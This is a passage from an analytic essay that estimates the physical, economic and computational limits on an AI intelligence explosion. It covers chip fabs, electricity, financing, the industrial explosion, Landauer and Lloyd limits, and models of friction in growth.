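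Most of that five-year delay comes from investors' caution. Going from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the final order takes about two years longer to arrive than the first. If OpenAI placed every order on the original schedule, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2032.

So far, buyers haven't been that cautious. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But a company that orders years ahead has to guess how much it will need. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 74 times as large in four and a half years, when a factory ordered today would open.

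The time it takes to build factories is a serious problem for a feedback loop. If AI becomes much better at research next year, the only factories ready to support it will be those ordered beforehand.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Luke Emberson's older *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

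None of this growth looks hyperbolic, though it can over short periods. The computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that pace, it would grow 16-fold in a year. But part of the increase came from switching to a more powerful chip, a gain that each new design can provide only once.

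Power use grows more slowly than computing because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. It also reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the reported 40%.

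### When AI would use all of today's electricity

The same division gives a growth rate for AI's total power use. If computing grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows 2.6/1.4, or about 1.86-fold. The time needed to reach a target is then

years = log(target/starting level) / log(1.86)

The world generates roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3,650 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, including cooling and other equipment. Growing from 30 gigawatts to a tenth of the world's supply, or 365 gigawatts, takes 4.0 years, and growing to all of it takes 7.8 years.

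Chips don't run at full load all the time, so this starting level is too high. Gartner (2026) forecasts that data centres of every kind will use 565 TWh in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, and that AI servers will account for 31% of that, or 175 TWh. The second row starts from this 175 TWh, which is a little low because it leaves out cooling.

| What grows | Growth per year | 10% of today's supply | 100% of today's supply |
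|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips at full load, with cooling | 1.86-fold | end of 2029 | late 2033 |
| AI servers' forecast consumption | 1.86-fold | early 2031 | late 2034 |
| All data centres | 1.26-fold | 2034 | 2044 |

The starting level has little effect on the dates. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, from E&E News, cites a think tank's figures showing that data centres used nearly 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, while Gartner puts the share at 1.4%. At 1.86-fold growth, this gap moves the dates by about six months. The growth rate affects them far more, as the last row shows.

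The projection shows how briefly the current growth rate can continue, but it can't show that AI will use that much electricity. Total electricity supply has recently risen by roughly 1,000 TWh a year. In the first row, AI alone would need more new supply than that each year from about 2029, and the amount needed would almost double every year. Transmission lines for 2033 would have to be in planning now. The percentages are also measured against today's supply, so AI could pass 100% without taking any electricity from other users.

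A shortage of electricity could slow AI less than the queues suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a data center typically costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Spending an extra $2 billion on expensive generators that are available sooner would raise the total by less than 5%. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Developers willing to pay high prices can use generators that would otherwise be too expensive, but manufacturers still have to build those generators.

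### Who pays for it

If servers account for three-quarters of a data centre's power, the same cost estimate implies that growing from 30 to 365 gigawatts would cost about $11 trillion over four years. Growing to 3,650 gigawatts would cost about $119 trillion, with $55 trillion of it falling in the last year. That is nearly half the world's annual output of about $120 trillion, and nobody could raise that much for data centres unless AI had already made the world much richer. A shortage of money would therefore slow the curve somewhere between the 10% and 100% marks, if nothing else had done so earlier.

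Big technology companies have paid for much of the expansion out of their profits. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled as a share of the American economy, from 0.7% to 1.4%.

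Anthropic is growing even faster. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Another three years of fourfold annual growth would take its yearly spending from $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion. Even so, Campbell Hutcheson concluded in an Epoch AI case study in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

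AI shares fell sharply that autumn, after Hutcheson's study. When a company's share price falls, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and lenders may become more cautious too. Most chips already on order will still arrive, so a fall in 2026 would mainly affect the data centres of 2028 and the chip factories of 2030. If investors regain confidence within a few months, it may have almost no effect.

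Investors have good reason to be careful about the longest projects, because a new chip factory earns nothing for four or five years and its owners can't know what AI companies will want by then. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. The *GATE* model, by contrast, implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion immediately, a result that Epoch AI itself considers dubious.

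### Factories that build factories

All these constraints are based on the assumption that people do the building. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers what would happen if AI could do any human job and control robots. The term "industrial explosion" describes robots and factories making more robots and factories, so that physical production accelerates without more workers.

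*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of such an explosion from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that makes all its own inputs.

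Suppose, using invented numbers, that $100 worth of machines and buildings can produce $70 worth of new ones a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If all of that goes into expansion, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. Today's economy doesn't grow this fast because there would be nobody to work in the new factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment.

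Using 2017 data on 402 American industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. The result doesn't depend on new technology, and robots are a small part of the cost. Ignoring running costs, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does the job as well as a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

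The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and many of its factories make consumer goods. Binder expects electricity generation to double about four years after human-level AI arrives, and to double again in another two. On that schedule, AI could use as much electricity in late 2033 as the whole world does now, without anyone else using less, only if human-level AI arrived by about the end of 2029 and every new power plant served data centres.

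Binder's argument is strongest against the claim that growth needs new ideas. Economists usually make that claim because they assume a fixed workforce, but an economy that can manufacture workers can grow by copying what it has. Binder also answers the weak-link argument. If people still have to do one task in twenty, those who did the other tasks can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. At one doubling a year, that takes more than four years.

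Because the tables average over thousands of products, they show how much steel and electronics machinery makers buy, but not how long a second company would need to build ASML's lithography machines. Rapid growth in robot production would also start from the existing robot industry, not from the average American factory. Production across all types of robots has doubled about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision gears for joints limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of human-level AI. Investors would have far more reason to build gear factories by then, but the gear supply wouldn't increase until those factories were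 running.

Governments could also refuse permission. Binder thinks at least one country would allow the robots and become so rich and powerful that the others would follow. Competition does put pressure on governments, but the table of lead times shows that getting permission already slows construction in a country that is racing to build data centres.

### Could energy double in weeks?

In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder drops the assumption of existing methods and asks how fast an energy system could reproduce itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. A solar economy could then grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about a week.

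Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a system that lasts one year, with thin panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. It generates the energy used to build it in 10.4 days. Based only on that figure, the system could double in 7 days. Including the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles raises the doubling time to 13 days, and including the time needed to process materials and build the plants raises it to 16.

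Some algae and bacteria self-replicate even faster, doubling every couple of hours in sunlight. But as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so they show only that physics allows self-replication at this pace.

The 16-day figure assumes decades of engineering advances and solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also applies only to energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips may be harder to multiply quickly. Even if everything worked, growth this fast couldn't last long. Growing from 18 terawatts, about the world's present energy use, to 100 terawatts would take 40 days, and by then the design would need more caesium and iodine than today's known reserves. Binder suggests taking iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium, but about three months later the panels would cover all the land on Earth.

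### What a Dyson sphere would take

Some forecasts assume that the growth continues in space, for example through a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho discuss the common claim that such projects would follow within a few years of automated AI research. They think AI might well improve that quickly, but they object that people have given little thought to how difficult a Dyson sphere is to build, despite thinking hard about how capable AI could become.

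Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose one technology, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate the time and resources needed. Similar work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, and they don't estimate how long a Dyson sphere would take.

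The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, 100 trillion times the world's average electricity supply, so growing from that supply to a Dyson sphere would take 47 doublings. At the slower of Binder's two rates, one doubling a year with existing technology, this would take 47 years. A Dyson sphere could therefore be built within decades of full automation if that rate also applied away from Earth. Finishing within three years would require doubling the energy supply every three and a half weeks from the first day, which is nearly Binder's faster rate, and keeping that up throughout construction. Most of this growth would have to happen in space, where a spacecraft on the most fuel-efficient path needs about three and a half months just to reach Mercury, an obvious source of material.

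### Could software get there first?

A software explosion wouldn't have to wait for new factories. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency would add as many AI workers as about seven years of hardware growth at 2.6-fold a year. In Forethought's retraining model, even with the weakest feedback, capability becomes infinite within 27 months, which is less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

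In November 2026, Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Leading-edge factories ordered now won't open by then, so such an explosion would have to run on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction.

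Whether software can keep improving without more chips depends mainly on how much the research relies on experiments. In the earlier example, where AI labour had a third of the weight in research, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency took 212 years with a fixed stock of chips. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the same equation gives 5.6 years. The growth rate of software efficiency then approaches 4.2-fold a year. This is very fast but still exponential, and it slows if the stock of chips stops growing.

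By the end of those 5.6 years, the laboratories would need about 200 times today's computing capacity. Even if energy efficiency improved by 40% every year, the chips would draw about 31 times as much power as they do today, or roughly a quarter of the world's present electricity supply.

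## Limits that physics sets on computation

People can always build more chip factories and power lines, though slowly, but no amount of construction can remove the limits set by the laws of physics. The limits furthest from current technology are the easiest to calculate, because they apply to every possible kind of computer.

### How much a kilogram can compute

To perform an operation, a computer has to change from one state to a distinguishably different one. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

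2E/(πħ) operations per second

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applies this limit to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², and gets a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Parallel processing doesn't raise this total, because splitting the energy equally among a million processors makes each run a million times more slowly.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit, mc²/h, which is about 1.4 × 10^50 per second for a kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the energy-time uncertainty relation. Lloyd's limit is four times higher and is based on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin.

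A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 calculations a second. If it weighs a kilogram with its packaging, and each calculation counts as one operation, Lloyd's limit is 119 doublings away. Reaching it would mean computing with the energy in the mass of the particles, which nobody knows how to do. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. For a computer that stores its bits on atomic nuclei, the paper gives about 10^39 operations a second, still 80 doublings away.

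### Expanding at the speed of light

A civilisation could also use more matter, but it can't reach that matter faster than light. By any given date, all the matter it has reached lies inside a finite sphere containing a finite amount of energy. It can have performed only a finite number of operations by then, so infinite computation by a finite date is impossible. Infinities that disappear when the quantity is measured on another scale, such as an infinite mean time between failures, don't require infinite computation.

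Sandberg noted that the volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows only as the cube of time. After t years, its growth rate is therefore about 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light years thick, so once the sphere is much larger than that, the number of stars inside it grows closer to the square of time than the cube.

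Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when exponential growth reaches this limit. If a civilisation's energy use grows at a continuous rate r, the radius of its territory has to grow at r/3, and the edge moves at the speed of light once the radius reaches 3c/r. With growth of 3% a year, that radius is 100 light years. If energy use doubled every year, it would be 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

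### The energy needed to erase a bit

Lloyd's formula limits how fast a computer can run with the energy it contains, even if it uses none of that energy up. A different limit applies to the energy a computer turns into heat.

Picture a bit as a box with one gas molecule in it. The molecule is in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. One way is to remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the gas fills only half the box. The pressure of a single molecule in a volume V is k_BT/V, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The work needed is

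∫ (k_BT/V) dV, from half the box to the whole box = k_BT ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. The temperature stays constant, so all of this work leaves as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, it comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that no other method can do better. Erasure halves the number of states the bit might be in, which lowers its entropy by k_B ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least that much entropy to appear somewhere else.

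Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each calculation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. The gap between this figure and Landauer's limit depends on how many bits each calculation erases. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and that about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at each step.

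| Assumed bits erased per calculation | Landauer minimum (joules) | H100 energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the old result only) | 4.6 × 10^−20 | 15 million |
| 480 (one per switching transistor) | 1.4 × 10^−18 | 500,000 |
| 4,800 (one per transistor) | 1.4 × 10^−17 | 50,000 |

Reversible logic can avoid even this limit. Von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least k_BT ln 2 of energy, but Landauer found that only operations that lose information have to. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps both inputs and flips a third bit only if both are 1, so a third bit that starts at 0 ends up as the AND of the other two.

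Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation. The computer can calculate an answer, copy it out, and then run backwards to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Nobody yet builds AI chips this way. Reversible circuits save energy by switching slowly, they need extra memory, and correcting their errors still requires some erasure.

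### How much better silicon chips can get

Ho and colleagues looked for the limit of the present technology, in which a chip throws away nearly all the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. They added up the energy of both:

energy per calculation = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the heat released when one transistor switches, N is the number of times transistors switch (and wires are charged) per calculation, C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length, and V is the voltage. Reliable switching takes perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy. Wires are the tighter constraint, partly because their capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years.

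One model estimates that silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, based on values drawn at random from a plausible range for each quantity. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about five, so a limit of 40 or 1,000 times would not be surprising. These figures compare 16-bit calculations. The model's limit for 4-bit calculations is 16 times higher, but that would help only where the lower precision is good enough.

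Chips have moved closer to this limit since 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that Meta's MTIA chip was already 1.5 times as efficient as the H100. Three years of 40% improvements would leave room for efficiency to rise by a further factor of about 75. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate around 2039, or around 2034 if the limit is one standard deviation lower and 2044 if it is one higher. The estimate applies to only one technology, and excludes reversible, analogue and optical computing, as well as chips that calculate inside their memory.

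### Moving data during training

A training run can hit a limit even if every chip is perfectly efficient. Developers split training among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results. Each chip's share of the main calculation, matrix multiplication, can be pictured as a cube. The number of calculations is proportional to the cube's volume, while the data the chip has to send and receive is proportional to the cube's surface area. If a developer uses eight times as many chips, each chip's cube is half as wide, with an eighth of the calculations but a quarter of the data. If the cubes are small enough, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

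*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a three-month training run can get before moving data limits it. With the H100 and the usual methods, the chips become noticeably less productive above about 10^28 calculations. The best available connections between chips would raise that threshold to about 10^30. At about 10^31, the run becomes impossible because of latency, the minimum delay in sending any signal. A model must finish each batch of data before starting the next, and each of its layers must wait for the one before, so extra chips can't shorten the sequence.

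At the growth rate of the time, 4.2-fold a year, the first of these limits was about three years away and the last about seven. Two years later, Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 calculations. That round figure is a factor of 100 below the first limit, so at the same growth rate the first limit is still about three years away and the latency limit about eight.

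Nvidia's newer servers connect 72 chips at high speed, where H100 servers usually connected eight. In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would perform about 2 × 10^28 calculations in three months if its chips were as efficient as the H100 and worked at 40% of their capacity, and if the 10 gigawatts also covered cooling and other equipment.

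Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections can increase the size of a training run by at most a factor of 100. Going further would take larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and either may be hard to achieve. But this limit applies only to a single run. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times more compute on experiments and abandoned models than on their final training runs. Most of that work consists of separate jobs that can run in parallel without exchanging data.

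### Dettmers's case against superintelligence

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that people who expect superintelligence treat intelligence as an abstraction and forget that computation is physical. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper, but a chip still has to move data to where it calculates, and larger memories are slower because the data is further away. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that calculated ten times faster, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

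Dettmers argues that the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs), the usual AI chips, peaked around 2018. He attributes later improvements to features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for matrix multiplication, and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

The economic part of Dettmers's argument is that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. For years, exponential improvement in chips offset this, so developers paid roughly constant amounts for steady gains. Without better chips, the cost of those gains grows exponentially, and in December 2025 Dettmers expected only one or two more years of scaling. On this argument, a superintelligence would face the same costs. It could fill gaps in what AI can do, but couldn't much improve chips or the transformer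 design, which is already nearly optimal. Dettmers does consider AI useful, and a month later was urging people to let AI agents write more than 90% of their code and text.

The point about number formats is sound. A number can't have less than one bit, so at most two more halvings remain after 4 bits. The claim that chips have stopped improving is weaker. Half a dozen one-off features in seven years look much like a trend of improvement, and by the efficiency estimate above, silicon still has considerable room to improve. Dettmers gives no calculation showing that the transformer is close to a physical optimum.

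Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that current models were trained on older chips, so the benefits of the newest hardware are yet to be seen. Together AI sells computing and has an interest in this view, but the utilisation figures are reasonable evidence that the hardware isn't exhausted. The potential gain is limited, however, because raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would be a one-time fivefold improvement.

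Chips could also get cheaper without getting better. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If manufacturing costs and profit margins fell towards zero, the same chip design would provide computing at about a tenth of the price.

The rule that steady progress needs exponential resources depends on how we measure progress, as the chess ratings showed. It also leaves out gains from software. Those gains depend on r, the returns to research, which nobody can derive from the physics of memory. Dettmers is most persuasive in arguing that better hardware design can add little more to a fixed stock of hardware, and much less persuasive about software.

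### A heat budget for the Earth

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Nachtrieb and Smith put the sunlight reaching the Earth at 5.5 million exajoules a year, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Starting from AI's 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the number of doublings that fit under the sunlight is

log₂(1.7 × 10^17 / 3 × 10^10) = 22.5

The table also shows how long AI would take to reach various levels if its power use kept growing 1.86-fold a year, the rate worked out in the previous section.

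| Level of power use | Watts | Doublings from 30 GW | Date at 1.86-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity supply | 3.7 × 10^12 | 6.9 | 2033 |
| World energy use | 1.8 × 10^13 | 9.2 | 2036 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 1°C | 1.7 × 10^15 | 15.8 | 2043 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 22.5 | 2051 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 53.5 | 2085 |

The third row follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which says that a body radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it. Raising its average surface temperature of 288 kelvin by one degree takes additional power equal to 4/288, or 1.4%, of the absorbed sunlight. This estimate ignores climate feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, which would make the date a year or two earlier.

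The table suggests that electricity supply would limit AI before heat does. AI's electricity use would match current world generation nine doublings before its heat warmed the planet by a degree, and someone would have to pay for all of that generation first. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, instead expect heat to be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) also treats heat as the nearer barrier and describes energy limits as "postponed to the future". Cooling data centers is already a problem, but it is one of engineering and water supply, not of the Earth's temperature.

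Zhu and Zhu point out that solar power adds almost no heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Dark panels on pale desert do absorb somewhat more than the sand would. Nuclear and fossil energy add new heat. Moving computers into space avoids the limit, but they can cool there only by radiation, because a vacuum carries no heat away. At 300 kelvin, a flat panel radiates about 920 watts per square metre from both sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs more than a square kilometre of panels.

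Exponential growth can quickly exhaust even huge reserves. The deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion, would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew 15% a year, it would last 147 years by Nachtrieb and Smith's formula. One of them works for the space company Blue Origin, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The formula assumes this growth rate, though, and energy use may not grow that fast for a century.

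### Problems that resist more intelligence

Some limits would remain even with unlimited energy. Yampolskiy (2015) lists several in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Once a computer has solved a game such as checkers, meaning that it can always choose a best move, no greater intelligence can play it better. Other problems are undecidable. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

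Many practical problems can be solved, but seem to need exponential work in the worst case. If the only way to find the right setting of n switches is to try all 2^n combinations, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more switches. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the energy limit to the whole universe. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), he found that the universe can't have performed more than 10^120 operations in its history, which is enough to try every combination of 398 switches.

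Yampolskiy goes too far in concluding that better solutions to such problems will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. SAT solvers find a setting of switches that satisfies a list of conditions, and better algorithms have improved them a great deal. Typical cases have a structure that a clever method can use, even if the worst cases don't. Similarly, undecidability prevents an AI system from checking every possible successor, but the system can still choose one that it is able to check. Nobody has shown that designing better AI requires solving the worst cases of any hard problem.

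Chaos limits prediction more firmly. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise by about 40. No amount of intelligence can remove this limit, because the missing information can come only from measuring the atmosphere. An AI system could still respond to the weather as it happens, which is often good enough.

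Experiments supply information that reasoning can't. Dettmers cites particle physics, where each test of a more fundamental theory needs a more expensive machine and the Large Hadron Collider has mostly ruled theories out. A superintelligent physicist might choose better experiments but would still have to wait for someone to build the next collider. Software research faces much less of this kind of delay.

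### From "limits exist" to "no explosion"

A limit stops growth soon only if it is close to the present level, and the limits above are very different distances away.

| Limit | Room left | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon efficiency | about 75-fold | Optical, analogue or reversible chips |
| Efficient size of one training run | about 100-fold | Better connections, larger batches |
| World electricity supply | about 120-fold | More power plants |
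| Landauer's limit (4,800 erasures) | about 20,000-fold | Reversible computing |
| Waste heat (1°C) | about 56,000-fold | Solar power, computing in space |
| Lloyd's limit per kilogram | about 10^35-fold | Nothing known |

Lloyd's limit is too high to help a critic of fast growth. The hyperbola in the first section, which becomes infinite after ten years, would pass the limit far less than a billionth of a second before the end. Landauer's limit is likewise too high to support much of the argument in which Jafari and colleagues use it to cap AI progress. At room temperature, it allows 30 gigawatts to erase 10^31 bits a second, around 100,000 times as many as today's chips erase with the same power, even assuming that each calculation erases 4,800 bits. The cap wouldn't apply to reversible hardware.

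Critics have a much better case with the limits in the first three rows, which AI could reach within about 15 years on present trends. Together, the limits on silicon and electricity allow roughly 10,000 times as much computing as at the end of 2025, which is only 13 doublings. If each doubling brings a small, constant gain, as Dettmers believes, 13 of them may not amount to an explosion. But all three limits depend on current technology or on how much people build, and none applies to improvements in software.

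The human brain shows that software and hardware together can be far more energy-efficient. It runs on about 20 watts, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. A training run of 10^26 calculations on H100s at full utilization uses 20 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 6,000 times as much. However, the training run covers far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the brain inherits some of its learning from evolution.

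Dettmers argues that human intelligence is already at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. If so, the limit comes from digestion and doesn't apply to machines. A data centre can draw a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million human brains.

The 30 gigawatts that AI chips could draw at the end of 2025 would support 1.5 billion minds of human ability if each used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, so physical limits don't rule out a very large population of them. Whether silicon can match the brain's efficiency is less certain. At the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, 20 watts would power about 6 × 10^15 calculations a second, while estimates of what it takes to match a brain commonly run from 10^13 to 10^17.

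## What friction, ceilings and changes of route do to the growth curve

AI's growth can slow before it reaches a physical limit, because waste, maintenance and poor coordination use up part of every gain. Whether this friction eventually levels off the growth curve depends on how quickly it grows compared with the feedback. Critics of explosive growth often argue that the curve must level off because all real processes have friction, but friction that grows too slowly wouldn't have that effect.

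### Solving the equation with friction

Take the hyperbolic case, dA/dt = kA², and subtract a loss proportional to capability:

dA/dt = kA² − cA

The constant c sets the strength of the friction. To solve the equation, let u = 1/A. Then du/dt = cu − k, and the solution is

1/A = k/c − (k/c − 1/A0)e^(ct)

If A0 is greater than c/k, the right-hand side falls to zero and capability becomes infinite at

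t* = −(1/c) ln(1 − c/(kA0))

If A0 equals c/k, the feedback and the friction cancel and capability never changes. If A0 is smaller, capability declines.

The table uses k = A0 = 1, with time in years. Its last column gives the date a forecaster would get by measuring the initial growth rate and assuming no friction.

| Friction (c) | Initial growth per year | Singularity (year) | Date from a friction-free fit |
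|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.56 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4.65 | 100 |
| 1 | 0% | none | none |

Friction that cancels half of the initial growth delays the singularity by less than five months. The forecaster's date is too late in every row with both friction and a singularity, because the percentage loss from friction stays the same while the percentage gain from feedback keeps rising. So slow growth caused by this kind of friction is a poor reason to expect slow growth later.

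The threshold at c/k matters more than the delay. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. As a rough translation into this equation, let c be 5 while k and A0 are 1. On its own, the loop would run down. But people also improve AI, so suppose that their work adds a constant amount h each year:

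dA/dt = A² − 5A + h

With h = 4, capability stays at 1. With h = 6, it rises to 2 and stops. With h = 6.5, it becomes infinite after 5.6 years. Two and a half years into that last case, about three years before the explosion, growth has slowed to 10% a year and looks as if it is levelling off. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a loop too weak to sustain itself today could still explode if outside effort carried capability past the threshold.

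Other kinds of friction can do more. If the loss is cA^q and the feedback is kA^p, with p above 1, there are three cases:

- If q is less than p, the friction becomes negligible at high capability. Growth still blows up if it starts above the threshold.
- If q equals p, the friction removes a constant fraction of the feedback. Losing 90% of it makes the singularity ten times as far away, and only a loss of 100% prevents it.
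- If q is greater than p, capability approaches a ceiling. For example, A² − 0.001A³ falls to zero when A reaches 1,000.

### Does friction grow fast enough?

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a well-known version of the saturation argument in a 2015 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical* (Carr, 2015). He credited the physicist Neil Gershenfeld with noting that the first part of a sigmoid, or S-curve, looks a lot like an exponential. Whatever looks exponential now, LeCun said, will very likely hit "some limit—physical, economical, societal" and then saturate. He was talking about ceilings, but he didn't say how high the ceiling is, and he didn't mention friction. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, goes further and claims that AI will run into limits "quite soon". That claim needs separate evidence for each limit.

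François Chollet comes closer to an argument about friction in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He accepts that self-improving systems exist but says they typically don't explode, because improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. An essay of his, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, adds diminishing returns and "counter-reactions", and concludes that such systems improve in a straight line or an S-curve. In the interview, he says there is no way to escape this friction, but concedes that his main example, science, is not "a mathematical proof of anything". *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* replies that civilisation has already grown exponentially. The history of population and output supports that reply, although progress that is linear on Chollet's scale of scientific significance could be exponential on another scale.

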